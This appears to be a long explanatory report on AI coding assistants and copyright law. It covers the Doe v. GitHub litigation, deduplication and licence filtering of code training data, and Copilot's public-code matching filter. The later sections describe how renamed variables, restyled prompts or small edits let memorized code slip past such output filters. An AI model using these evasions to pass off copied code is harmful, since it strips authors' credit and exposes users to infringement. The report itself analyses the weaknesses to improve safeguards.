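The programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a California federal court on 3 November 2022, and proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose licensed code was on GitHub. In their complaint, they estimated minimum damages under section 1202 at $9 billion. They assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful output, and that each output broke the law three times by omitting the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. That made 3.6 million violations at $2,500 each.

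The programmers sued under section 1202 and for breach of contract, and brought many other claims. They did not allege copyright infringement, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, EFF (2025), a digital rights group, point out. An infringement claim would have required registered copyrights, which few open-source authors have, and the defendants would have argued that training on public code is fair use.

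In May 2023 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed most of those claims, including the section 1202(a) claim. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists fraud and interference with a contractual relationship among the other claims that failed. Tigar allowed the contract claims and the main section 1202(b) claims to continue. But he held that the programmers could seek only an injunction, not damages, because none of them had shown that Copilot had output their own code. They then amended the complaint to add examples of their own code that Copilot had output when they prompted it with the code's opening lines.

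### The requirement of identical copies

GitHub and the other defendants argued that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of a work. Tigar agreed in January 2024. Earlier decisions had applied the same reasoning to other goods. In a 2020 case over engagement rings, for example, the judge found no violation because the defendant had made its own similar rings rather than copying a ring exactly and removing the designer's engraved mark.

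The programmers wrote in their complaint that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but that "even more often it is a modification", according to the court's order in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), a law firm's note on the January ruling, explains that Tigar relied on this admission against them.

The programmers tried again, partly by citing research on memorization. In June 2024 Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims permanently. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* quotes his remark that the programmers had not identified a "single example" of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work. He also noted that the research they cited had found Copilot rarely reproduced memorized code in ordinary use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA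 claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that the contract claims survived.

Under Tigar's rule, the programmer who wrote the retry function would have no section 1202(b) claim, because the assistant changed two variable names. The rule would also exclude most near-verbatim output, although Xu and colleagues' experiments show that some of it is almost certainly copied. A supplier could also easily avoid such claims by using software to rename a variable in every suggestion. However, the rule is easy to apply, and it lets a judge dismiss weak claims before the expensive exchange of documents begins.

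Other federal judges had disagreed about whether the rule existed. On 27 September 2024 Tigar allowed an immediate appeal on that question, which he called a "controlling question of law", and the Ninth Circuit accepted the case on 19 December (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*, 2025). Tigar put the rest of the lawsuit on hold (Germano, *Do As I Say, Not As I Code*, 2025).

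### What the Ninth Circuit decided

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal in February 2026. Judge Eric Miller's opinion for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) began with standing, the requirement that plaintiffs have suffered an injury or face a real risk of one. The programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. According to their complaint, Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, becomes more likely to do so as the model grows, and had already produced "essentially verbatim" copies of some of their work.

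The plaintiffs lost because the panel found that Copilot had not removed anything. Miller wrote that the allegations showed Copilot and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, creating "new works that never contained" the copyright management information (CMI). The original file on GitHub keeps its header, and Copilot's output never had one to remove.

This fairly describes how a model usually comes to omit a notice, since it can memorize a function without linking it to the header, and nobody deletes anything. The phrase "new works" is harder to apply to a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. For purposes of infringement, such a passage is a copy however the model produced it. Under section 1202(b), the only question is whether someone removed the notice, so the panel could find that nobody had without deciding whether the output was an infringing copy. Defendants in infringement cases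 will probably quote "new works" anyway.

The panel does not appear to have adopted Tigar's requirement of identical copies, even though the appeal was about that question. It asked whether the defendants had removed or altered CMI "from copies of existing protected works", and held that alleging that a similar work lacks the CMI is not enough without facts showing removal. This wording comes from *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants. CCIA adds that, according to the court, a substantially similar work is not automatically immune, and similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. CCIA had little reason to volunteer these limits on a ruling for the side it supported, which makes its account of them more credible.

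The difference could matter in a case with better evidence. If a company took a GPL library, deleted the headers, renamed a few variables and sold the result, Tigar's rule would excuse the company because its copy is not identical. Under the panel's test, the library's author could still win by proving the deletion, and the close match between the two programs would help prove it.

The panel refused to consider a second theory, that the defendants had stripped CMI from the code while preparing it for training, because it held that the programmers had forfeited it. Their opening brief, the *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), discussed the intentional removal of their CMI in its account of the facts. But according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue the theory.

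Another plaintiff can still raise the training-stage theory, which fits the panel's test much better than the output theory. A supplier that runs a program to strip headers from downloaded files has removed CMI from actual copies. StarCoder's developers also replaced the email addresses in their training data, and an email address can identify an author. But they did this to protect people's privacy, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that they had reason to expect infringement. A plaintiff would face a further obstacle if training is fair use. In 2025 a California judge ruled for Meta on a section 1202(b) claim over books, reasoning that a company cannot be concealing an infringement if its use of the works was lawful.

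The appeal did not cover the two contract claims or copyright infringement, which the programmers had never alleged. The ruling therefore does not make Copilot's output legally safe to use, and an author who finds his function in someone's product can still sue for infringement.

### The argument over a right to be credited

Most programmers who publish under the MIT licence ask only for credit. The groups that filed briefs in the appeal disagreed mainly about whether section 1202(b) protects that wish independently of any infringement.

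EFF argued that the programmers' reading would turn section 1202 into a freestanding right of attribution, because it would make people liable when CMI is "simply missing" from a new work. US copyright law gives authors no such general right. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for EFF, called the ruling a win for programmers and internet users. In a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, another industry group, CCIA (2025) had similarly warned that people who make memes or alter images often lose the CMI along the way and could face lawsuits.

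The meme example is weaker than it sounds, because the knowledge requirements already protect most people who crop a picture without thinking about the law. They would give less protection to a company in GitHub's position, which knows that its tool can reproduce training code and omit the licence. The industry's better argument is that a penalty of at least $2,500 per violation, multiplied by hundreds of millions of outputs, could far exceed any harm to the authors, as the complaint's figure of $9 billion illustrates.

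The programmers argued in their brief that nothing in the text, context or purpose of section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. The statute does not contain the word "identical", so they seem to be right about the text. The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and STM, an association of scientific publishers, supported the programmers and argued that requiring an identical copy also conflicts with international copyright treaties that the United States has signed. STM was particularly concerned about written works, which a copier can easily alter.

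Six months before the ruling, *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, took a middle position by proposing an identical-copy requirement specifically for claims against language models. Bersh also found that courts apply the intent element weakly. If she is right, judges need another way to screen out claims over the huge number of outputs that merely resemble earlier works, and an identical-copy requirement would provide one. But it would also exclude claims over a 300-line module with one changed line, which is much stronger evidence of copying than an exact match of six ordinary lines. Requiring a long and distinctive match would separate these cases better, though it would be harder to apply early in a lawsuit.

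### What happens after the ruling

A losing party normally has 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing. If the programmers asked for one, the opinion could still change. If they did not, they have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

On 17 September, one day after the decision, Anthropic cited it against music publishers suing over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Anthropic argued that the ruling supported its request to dispose of their DMCA claim, and both sides' motions were due for a hearing on 21 October. The decision binds the trial judge because her court is in California. It should help Anthropic with notices missing from Claude's answers, but much less with any claim that Anthropic stripped notices from lyrics before training, since the panel left that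 theory undecided.

Unlike the programmers, the music publishers also allege copyright infringement. They asked the judge to rule that Anthropic had infringed 499 lyrics by copying them in training and in Claude's output. Those claims would continue even if Anthropic defeated all the DMCA claims.

### Breaking a licence as a contract or as infringement

The programmers' remaining claims are for breach of contract. They allege breaches of the open-source licences' attribution terms and of GitHub's own policies on selling its users' code. According to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, the first claim is that Copilot reproduces portions of the licensed code without the attribution the licences require.

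The alternative is an infringement claim like the one in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains. The project released it under the Artistic License, which allowed copying "provided that" the copier kept the notices and described any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the project's files in a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the references to the licence.

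The trial judge thought that Katzer had at most broken a contract, and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed. An owner who licenses a work generally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement, but only for uses within the licence. Under the governing California law, the words "provided that" usually create a condition, so copying without meeting it is infringement. The court added that open-source authors have real economic interests in these terms even though they charge nothing, since credit can bring a project users and contributors. Back in the trial court, Jacobsen again failed to get an injunction, because he had not shown enough evidence of harm. The case ended in 2010 with a settlement in which Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and stop using the files.

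The Ninth Circuit added a limit in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. The game's terms banned such programs, but players who used one were not copying or distributing anything without the right to do so, so breaking the ban was only a breach of contract. To support an infringement claim, a term has to limit something that copyright reserves to the owner. Attribution and copyleft terms usually do, because they apply when someone copies or distributes the code. The MIT licence grants its permission "subject to the following conditions", and version 2 of the GPL also uses "provided that".

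The choice between a contract claim and an infringement claim affects an unknowing developer far more than it affects GitHub. GitHub can read every licence in the repositories it hosts, so a court could find that it accepted the terms by using the code, although it denies any breach. A developer who has never heard of the library has not agreed to its licence, so the library's author has to rely on infringement.

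## Removing duplicates and restrictively licensed code from training data

A developer who has never heard of a library can't comply with its licence, so the best protection is an assistant that doesn't copy the library. Before training, suppliers can remove repeated files, which makes memorization less likely, and leave out code under licences such as the GPL, which reduces the harm when the model copies anyway.

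### Why code repeats so much

GitHub lets anyone fork a repository, which creates a complete copy under another owner's name. Developers also paste a library's source into their own projects so that those projects build without downloading it, a practice called vendoring. A popular library can therefore appear in thousands of repositories, often in several versions.

Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this repetition in *The Stack* while building an open dataset for training code models. They downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.76 billion files, only 5.28 billion of them distinct. On average, each file existed in about ten identical copies.

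### Finding exact and near duplicates

Software finds identical files by computing a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that depends on every character. *Granite Code Models* (2024), which describes a family of models from IBM, reports using the SHA-256 hash and deleting any file whose hash had already appeared. This is fast and reliable, but it misses a copy with even one extra space, because the copy's hash is completely different.

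Near-duplicate detection instead cuts each file into short runs of neighbouring words and measures how many runs two files share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of runs in both files divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If punctuation is ignored, the line `for v in values: total += v` has five runs of two words: "for v", "v in", "in values", "values total" and "total v". A copy that renames `v` to `r` also has five, but shares only "in values" and "values total" with the original. The two lines have eight different runs between them, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

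Comparing every pair among the 317 million permissively licensed files in The Stack would take about 50 quadrillion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of this work. A hash function gives every run an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each file. In the example, each of the eight runs is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two lines keep the same number only when one of the two shared runs gets the smallest, so the chance of a match is 2/8, which is exactly their Jaccard similarity. Kocetkov and colleagues repeated this with 256 hash functions. For very similar files, the share of matching numbers estimates the similarity to within about two percentage points.

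BigCode, the project that made The Stack, treated files as near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.85, and removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of their volume. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, the project's walkthrough of the method, lists a threshold of 0.7 instead, so the setting probably changed between versions. Granite also used 0.7.

To avoid comparing every pair of files, the software splits each file's numbers into groups called bands and looks only for files that agree on a whole band. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this to about 6.6 billion files, computing 255 numbers per file and splitting them into 17 bands of 15. Two files with similarity J agree on a given band with probability J¹⁵. For Go, R and Rust, one shared band was enough to link two files, while Python and JavaScript files needed three. The table shows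 what these settings imply.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a link with one shared band | Chance of a link with three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.85 | 79% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 71% |
| 0.95 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Two Python files that would only just count as duplicates in The Stack would therefore usually both be kept here, unless a chain of other similar files connected them. Tu and colleagues also kept about half of each group of near-duplicates, so if 200 projects contained almost the same file, the model would still train on about 100 copies. That may suit a dataset meant to improve coding skill, but it is a weak defence against memorization, because even a second copy makes a passage much easier to extract. Granite kept only one file from each group. The training version of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, drawn from 224 million repositories,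 is also deduplicated, though the company publishes the near-duplicates separately.

### What happened when researchers retrained models

In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text with and without duplicates. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, the models trained with duplicates generated ten times as many memorized tokens as those trained without them. Also in 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that privacy attacks were much less successful against models retrained on data without repeated sequences, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

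Later work suggests that exact matching is too narrow. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from model input, cites a finding that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact duplicates do. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a more direct test, on 177 email addresses that models had come to reproduce during fine-tuning although the data contained no exact duplicates of them. When the researchers removed the text that contained the same names and repeated the fine-tuning, only 10 of the addresses were still memorized.

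The tenfold figure may not hold for code, since the 2025 review calls it uncertain whether duplication affects code and prose differently. Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter Python models on both versions of their data, but they tested how well the models programmed, not how much they copied. The table gives the percentage of short programming problems, from two standard sets, for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests.

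| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All licences, exact duplicates removed | 36.7% | 53.6% |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed too | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Permissive licences, exact duplicates removed | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Permissive licences, near-duplicates removed too | 37.0% | 54.7% |

Removing near-duplicates raised every score by 7 to 10 points, so a supplier has a reason to remove them even if it doesn't care about copying. Restricting the training data to permissively licensed code lowered the scores by 6 to 10 points. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of either effect may not carry over to a modern assistant.

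### What deduplication leaves behind

Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 and found that a model can memorize even a passage it sees only once. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that deduplication makes strings equally common but not equally easy to memorize, so models still memorize some much earlier than others. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage, according to research summarized in *FictionalQA* (2025), so they may memorize passages from data that was deduplicated enough for a smaller model.

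The usual method also compares whole files, but developers often copy single functions. If two unrelated 400-line files both contain the 20-line retry function from the GPL library, they share about 20 lines out of 780, a similarity of roughly 0.03. Software that looks for near-duplicate files would keep both, and hundreds more like them. CodeParrot's training data had this problem.

Small edits can also keep a copied file from being detected. If a file has 1,000 different words and is compared by its overlapping runs of five words, changing one word alters five runs. Changing 16 widely spaced words leaves the similarity at 0.851, and changing a seventeenth lowers it to 0.843. A fork that renames one variable in 17 places could therefore fall below The Stack's similarity cutoff and count as a new file.

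Thoroughly rewritten code is even harder to remove, because text matching misses it. Meeus and colleagues suggest semantic deduplication, which converts each function into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removes functions whose lists are very close. They did not test this as a remedy, and the best similarity threshold is unknown. The method could also remove the variety that teaches a model to program, since functions with similar meanings are often different people's answers to the same exercise.

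Meanwhile, suppliers are deliberately adding rewritten code to training data. Tu and colleagues used a model to turn existing programs into exercises with solutions and tests, producing about 150 billion tokens. In one experiment, replacing half of the ordinary code with this material raised a small model's score on one benchmark by 8.4 points. Text matching would not detect most of these solutions as copies of the original programs.

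### How The Stack filters licences

Kocetkov and colleagues wanted only code under permissive licences. They took the licences for 26.4 million repositories from GitHub's public records and ran a licence detector on the other 110.9 million. The detector found no licence for more than 80% of repositories. Since code without a licence remains under ordinary copyright, they left it out. If a repository had several licence files, all of them had to be permissive.

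Keeping only permissively licensed code reduced the data from 29.6 to 3.1 terabytes. The first version still included some code under weak copyleft licences such as the Mozilla Public License, which the researchers had wrongly classed as permissive. They corrected their list of permissive licences after running their experiments, and estimated that the mistake affected less than 0.5% of the Python data.

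Developers can also opt out of The Stack. A search tool called "Am I in The Stack" shows whether the dataset contains their repositories. They can then submit their GitHub username, and the project removes all public repositories under that name from the next release. Anyone who downloads The Stack must agree to use the latest permitted version. Before training StarCoder, BigCode removed the code of people who had opted out. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, The Stack v3 has a similar process that removes code in later patch releases.

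An opt-out covers the developer's own account but not copies in other people's repositories. Files have ten copies on average, so much of a popular developer's code could remain in the training data. An opt-out also does not change a model that has already finished training.

### Katzy and colleagues' test

*An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) checked six public datasets for code under the GPL and the similar AGPL. Two of the datasets, The Stack v1 and RedPajama, were meant to contain only permissively licensed code. The other four were not filtered by licence.

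Researchers searched the datasets for GPL and AGPL code in two ways. First, they downloaded 35 million files from repositories under those licences and looked for dataset files with the same SHA-256 hashes. Then they searched for the licences' names in the comment at the top of each dataset file, where programmers usually put the licence.

| Dataset | Filtered by licence? | Files | Also in a copyleft repository | Copyleft licence in the opening comment |
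|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 262.7 million | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 28.8 million | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 115.1 million | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | No | 71.1 million | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | No | 18.7 million | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | No | 18.0 million | 22.8% | 4.6% |

Every dataset had licence inconsistencies. Of 514 million files, 38 million had an exact copy in a copyleft repository, and of 171 million opening comments, 16 million named a strong copyleft licence. These totals count a file once for each dataset it appears in, so 38 million matches can come from 35 million downloaded files.

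The 38 million matches are weak evidence that anyone broke a licence, and Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that a duplicate alone does not show whether someone did. A GPL project may lawfully include a file from an MIT project, and the file then appears in both. GitHub-Code had the lowest overlap of the six datasets although it had no licence filter, so the overlap depends on more than filtering.

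The opening comments are better evidence, and they show that filtering works fairly well. About 14 million of the 16 million were in the four unfiltered datasets, where 6.3% of files had one, compared with 0.7% in the two filtered datasets. But filtering still left more than two million such files in The Stack v1. Some of these may be false alarms, because a comment can offer a choice between the MIT licence and the GPL. The search would also miss copyleft files that have no opening comment or have lost it.

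Katzy and colleagues also counted about 11 million comments that discouraged copying without naming a copyleft licence. This figure is probably too high, because one of their search phrases, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard text of the permissive BSD licences.

### How a copied file changes its licence

Suppose a developer copies the file containing the retry function from the GPL library into a project under the MIT licence. If he leaves the GPL header in place, it will name a different licence from the project's. If he deletes the header, anyone who copies the file from his project will see only the MIT licence and reasonably follow it.

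A licence filter can make the same mistake. The Stack includes a file if at least one repository that contains it has a permissive licence. This rule is sensible for MIT code that someone has copied into a GPL project, since the original permission still applies. But if 39 projects have a file under the GPL and one has wrongly relabelled it as MIT, the rule still includes the file. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledged this risk and asked users to report such files.

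Checking each file's header would catch copies that kept it. To catch the others, a dataset's builders would have to find the repository that had the code first, and even the earliest copy on GitHub may have come from somewhere else. Katzy and colleagues' exact matching would also miss a file whose indentation had changed from four spaces to two.

### Permissive code still needs attribution

Even a perfect licence filter would not stop a model from producing infringing copies, because permissive licences still require a notice, which models usually leave out. Kocetkov and colleagues stress that each file in The Stack keeps its own licence, which users must respect.

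Filtering out restrictively licensed code makes license violations easier to fix, because adding a missing notice is simpler than replacing a GPL function, but the company has to discover the copy first.

Few authors waive the right to be credited. In The Stack's survey, the Unlicense and CC0, the two common licences that require no attribution, covered about 0.5% of repositories, compared with 9.6% for MIT alone. A dataset restricted to those two licences would avoid the attribution problem, except for relabelled files, but it would probably be too small to train a competitive model.

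Cleaning can also remove authors' notices. The cleaning software for UltraData-Code rewrites licence text in 122 of the dataset's 160 file types. If this deletes a notice, the model cannot learn which code the notice belongs to. The deletion might also be the kind of removal during data preparation that the Ninth Circuit left undecided in *Doe v. GitHub*, though a plaintiff would still have to prove intent and knowledge.

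### Changing how the model trains

Suppliers can also change how they train the model. The goldfish loss, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, skips a fixed fraction of tokens, such as one in four, when calculating the model's error. The model still receives these tokens as input but is not trained to predict them, so it has to guess them when generating text. In tests on ordinary text, models trained this way reproduced far less of their training data and scored almost as well on general benchmarks.

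With one token in four left out, a 100-token passage contains about 25 that the model has to guess. If it guesses each one correctly half the time, it will reproduce the whole passage about three times in 100 million attempts. If the code is predictable and it guesses correctly 90% of the time, it will reproduce the passage in about 7% of attempts. The method therefore works best on unusual code, which is also the code most likely to be under copyright. But a wrong guess may only change a variable name, leaving a near-verbatim copy that could still infringe.

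The goldfish loss chooses which tokens to leave out based on the tokens just before them, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. An edited copy may have different gaps, and the model can then learn from one version what it missed in another. The goldfish loss therefore works best after near-duplicates have been removed from the data.

Unlearning tries to remove particular passages from a model that has already trained on them. Meeus and colleagues tested two methods on memorized functions. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model away from the memorized text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains it to prefer an alternative, and worked best when the alternative was a rewritten function with the same behaviour. Both methods reduced the model's coding ability somewhat, and neither was especially suited to verbatim or functional copies. Preferring a rewrite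 makes sense for copyright, which protects the text, but less so for a company that wants to keep its business rules secret. Either way, the supplier must first know which functions the model has memorized.

Unlearning may do little to reduce the supplier's liability for training. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that infringement is complete when someone copies a work without permission, so changing the model later can at most reduce the damages. They compare the supplier to a thief who returns what he stole. Their argument assumes that training infringes, which the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rejected for the books in that case. Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend that suppliers prove their data is lawful before training on it, but they call it unrealistic to find and remove every protected work from such large datasets.

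## Filters that block matching output

A model can still reproduce some code even when its supplier has carefully cleaned the training data, so some suppliers add an output filter. The filter compares generated code with an index of existing code and blocks matches. GitHub introduced one for Copilot in June 2022.

### Copilot's "Suggestions matching public code" setting

Copilot users can set "Suggestions matching public code" to Allow or Block, but anyone who gets Copilot through an employer has the employer's setting. According to GitHub, Block withholds any suggestion that, together with the code around it, matches or nearly matches about 150 characters of public code. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) explains that the comparison ignores whitespace, so indenting a copied function differently should not get it past the filter.

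GitHub's filter checks output against an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com, which GitHub refreshes every few months. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. It may also lack repositories deleted before the last refresh, although a model may have trained on them. The newest code may be missing too, but this matters less because the model has probably not trained on it either. GitHub describes no exception for any licence, so the filter should block MIT-licensed code as readily as GPL-licensed code.

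Block does not work in every Copilot product. GitHub's *Application card*, which documents Copilot's agents, lists three exceptions.

| Product | What can happen when the setting is Block |
|---|---|
| Suggestions in a code editor | Copilot withholds the matching suggestion |
| Cloud agent, which works on a task alone and proposes changes | The agent uses the matching code, and its log links to the public copy |
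| Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal | The tool may write matching code anyway |
| Spark, which builds whole apps from a description | Spark may write matching code anyway, with no link to the source |

According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), GitHub added the links to the cloud agent's log in February 2026. GitHub's desktop app and programs built with its Copilot toolkit run on the CLI, so they probably have the same gap as the CLI. A company that sets Block for all its staff can therefore still receive matching code from agents, which write far more code at a time than an editor suggests.

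### How a filter finds a match

GitHub has not published its method, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree. Before anyone uses the model, software indexes every run of ten consecutive tokens in the training data. While the model writes, the software checks whether the next token would complete an indexed run. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero, and the model chooses another.

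The index is a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a long row of zeros. To record a run of tokens, the software uses several hash functions to compute positions in the row and changes those positions to ones. To look up a run, it computes the positions the same way and checks whether they are all ones. Every recorded run passes this check, but an unrecorded run occasionally passes too, because other runs have set the same positions.

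The designer chooses the false-alarm rate f, and the index then needs −ln f / (ln 2)² bits per run, or about 9.6 bits at a rate of 1%. Ippolito and colleagues indexed the Pile, an 800 GB text collection. Recording every ten-token run would have taken 40.5 GB, so they kept only runs that occurred at least ten times, which took 1.6 GB. One processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

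A simpler filter discards matching output after the model has finished generating. The system can then show nothing, as Copilot does, or generate again. Generating again fails when the model gives a memorized passage such high probability that it keeps producing it. Replacing single tokens avoids this problem but suits prose better than code, where the replacement may break the program or merely rename a variable.

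### An exact copy and a renamed copy

The 20-line retry function from the GPL library has 478 characters, not counting spaces. The table shows how a filter that blocks any unbroken match of at least 150 characters would handle three versions of the function.

| Version | Longest unbroken match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 478 characters, the whole function | Blocked |
| `wait` and `grudges` renamed | About 210 characters, mainly lines 7 to 16 | Blocked |
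| `r` renamed to `resp` as well | 106 characters, lines 1 to 4 | Shown |

The third change breaks up the long match because `r` occurs once in each of five consecutive lines. Anyone who compared the version that passes the filter with the original would still recognize it as a copy, because it keeps the joke about knocking, the four odd numbers and the needless wait at the end.

A developer could receive this version without trying to avoid the filter. Code models tend to follow the names already in a file, so if the developer's other functions use `resp` for a server's reply, the model may well use it too when reproducing memorized code. GitHub says its filter also catches near matches, which might include this one, but it has not explained what counts as near.

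### What happened when researchers tested blocking

Ippolito and colleagues ran the first systematic test of exact-match blocking. They prompted the GPT-Neo models, an open family trained on the Pile, with the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the training data. Without a filter, the largest model (6 billion parameters) continued more than 12,000 passages word for word. With the MemFree filter, it continued only four word for word, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the training data and so were not in the filter's index.

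Close copies were much harder to stop. MemFree usually changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens. The model would misspell a word, alter the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then often return to the memorized text. Similarity to the original fell considerably, especially for passages with many copies, but some outputs, many of them lists of numbers, stayed so close that a reader would call them copied.

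They also tested Copilot with Block on. When they typed the opening of the Quake function, Copilot stopped before completing it. When the prompt was in a different style, Copilot wrote the rest of the function in that style and the filter let it through. Some copies passed without restyling because the model had made a small mistake or changed the capitalization. A few passed with only their spacing changed, although GitHub said the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers suspected that it treated tabs and spaces differently. They sent their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing it, so GitHub may have fixed some of these problems since.

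An ordinary prompt produced a similar failure the same year. According to DevClass, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, typed only the comment "sparse matrix transpose", and Copilot's top suggestion closely followed his own matrix-transpose code and some of his comments, without attribution, even though he had set matching suggestions to Block. Another developer got similar results, so Copilot was not simply drawing on Davis's own files. Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the code was "similar, but different."

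Later research suggests that slightly altered copies are common. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a passage from an English book that a model would continue exactly 0.07% of the time and within five edits of the original 41% of the time. For another passage, the chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy within two edits was 64%. These examples are from prose, and code may behave differently. Text filters are even less likely to match functional copies.

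*An Empirical Study of Code Clones from Commercial AI Code Generators* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that Type 1 and Type 2 clones made up as much as 7.5% of the output of three commercial products. Type 2 clones are more likely to pass a filter like Copilot's because their names have been changed. The study measured how often the products produced clones, not how many clones a filter stops.

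There is no public figure for how many altered copies Copilot's filter lets through, or how many harmless suggestions it discards. GitHub could measure the first by changing more and more names in known copies and reporting the share the filter blocks at each stage. Outsiders can try individual examples, as Ippolito and colleagues did, but they don't have the filter's index.

### Choosing how long a match must be

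A filter with a shorter minimum match length catches more altered copies but also blocks more ordinary code. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* describes one of the strictest designs.

The system in that 2025 paper records every run of 25 characters in the protected texts, so it finds every exact quotation of at least that length. It then joins overlapping matches into one quotation. For example, 185 matches, each starting one character after the last, make a quotation of 25 + 185 − 1 = 209 characters.

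A 25-character limit would catch all three versions of the retry function. It would also catch `for attempt in range(tries):`, which has exactly 25 characters, not counting spaces, and which thousands of programmers have probably written. A 150-character limit would allow both that line and the joke.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify* (2026) found that a filter for ten-token matches, with an index of 4,935 passages, blocked 0.14% of tokens in ordinary text. The researchers had expected this rate to rise with the size of the index, but doubling the index left it unchanged. Even the larger index held only 2.24 million runs, which is tiny compared with all public code on GitHub, and code is more repetitive than prose.

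The effect of a 0.14% rate depends on what the filter does after a match. If the blocked tokens were spread evenly, about half of all 500-token answers would contain at least one. A filter that replaces single tokens would make one small change in a typical affected answer, while a filter that discards whole answers would discard about half of all answers. Ippolito and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked reference summaries of scientific papers against their index. Only 1.4% of the ten-token runs were in the index, but 87% of the summaries contained at least one of these matching runs. A product that withholds whole suggestions, as Copilot does, therefore needs a long minimum match.

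Even a filter set at 150 characters can block routine work. *Disabled "Suggestions Matching Public Code"*, a guide by Copilot user samqbush, advises against asking for a complete `pom.xml` when Block is on and recommends asking for it in sections. The file configures Maven, a tool that builds Java programs, and much of it is the same in every project. One user's advice is weak evidence of how often the filter blocks routine work, but developers who regularly run into the problem have a reason to turn the filter off.

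Suppliers could reduce such blocking by leaving some material out of the index. Ippolito and colleagues suggest this for sources that a model may acceptably reproduce, such as legal documents. For code, licence texts and standard configuration files would be easy choices. Leaving out everything that appears in hundreds of repositories would be riskier, because all those copies may come from one GPL library.

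### What a filter changes legally

Blocking removes many of the long literal copies that would be easiest to prove in court. It may also be a condition of the supplier's indemnity, as it is for Copilot. A developer who kept the filter on can cite that as evidence of care, which could help where damages depend on fault, as in Germany, or when asking a US court for the innocent infringer's reduction. Neither the indemnity nor the evidence of care affects whether the developer is liable.

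A suggestion that passes the filter can still infringe. Graveley's answer to Davis may explain why the filter didn't block the code, but a court would ask whether the similar parts were protected by copyright.

The filter could matter more for claims about missing licence notices. If courts adopted the identical-copy rule that GitHub and Microsoft defended in *Doe v. GitHub*, a filter that blocked long exact copies would protect a supplier from most such claims.

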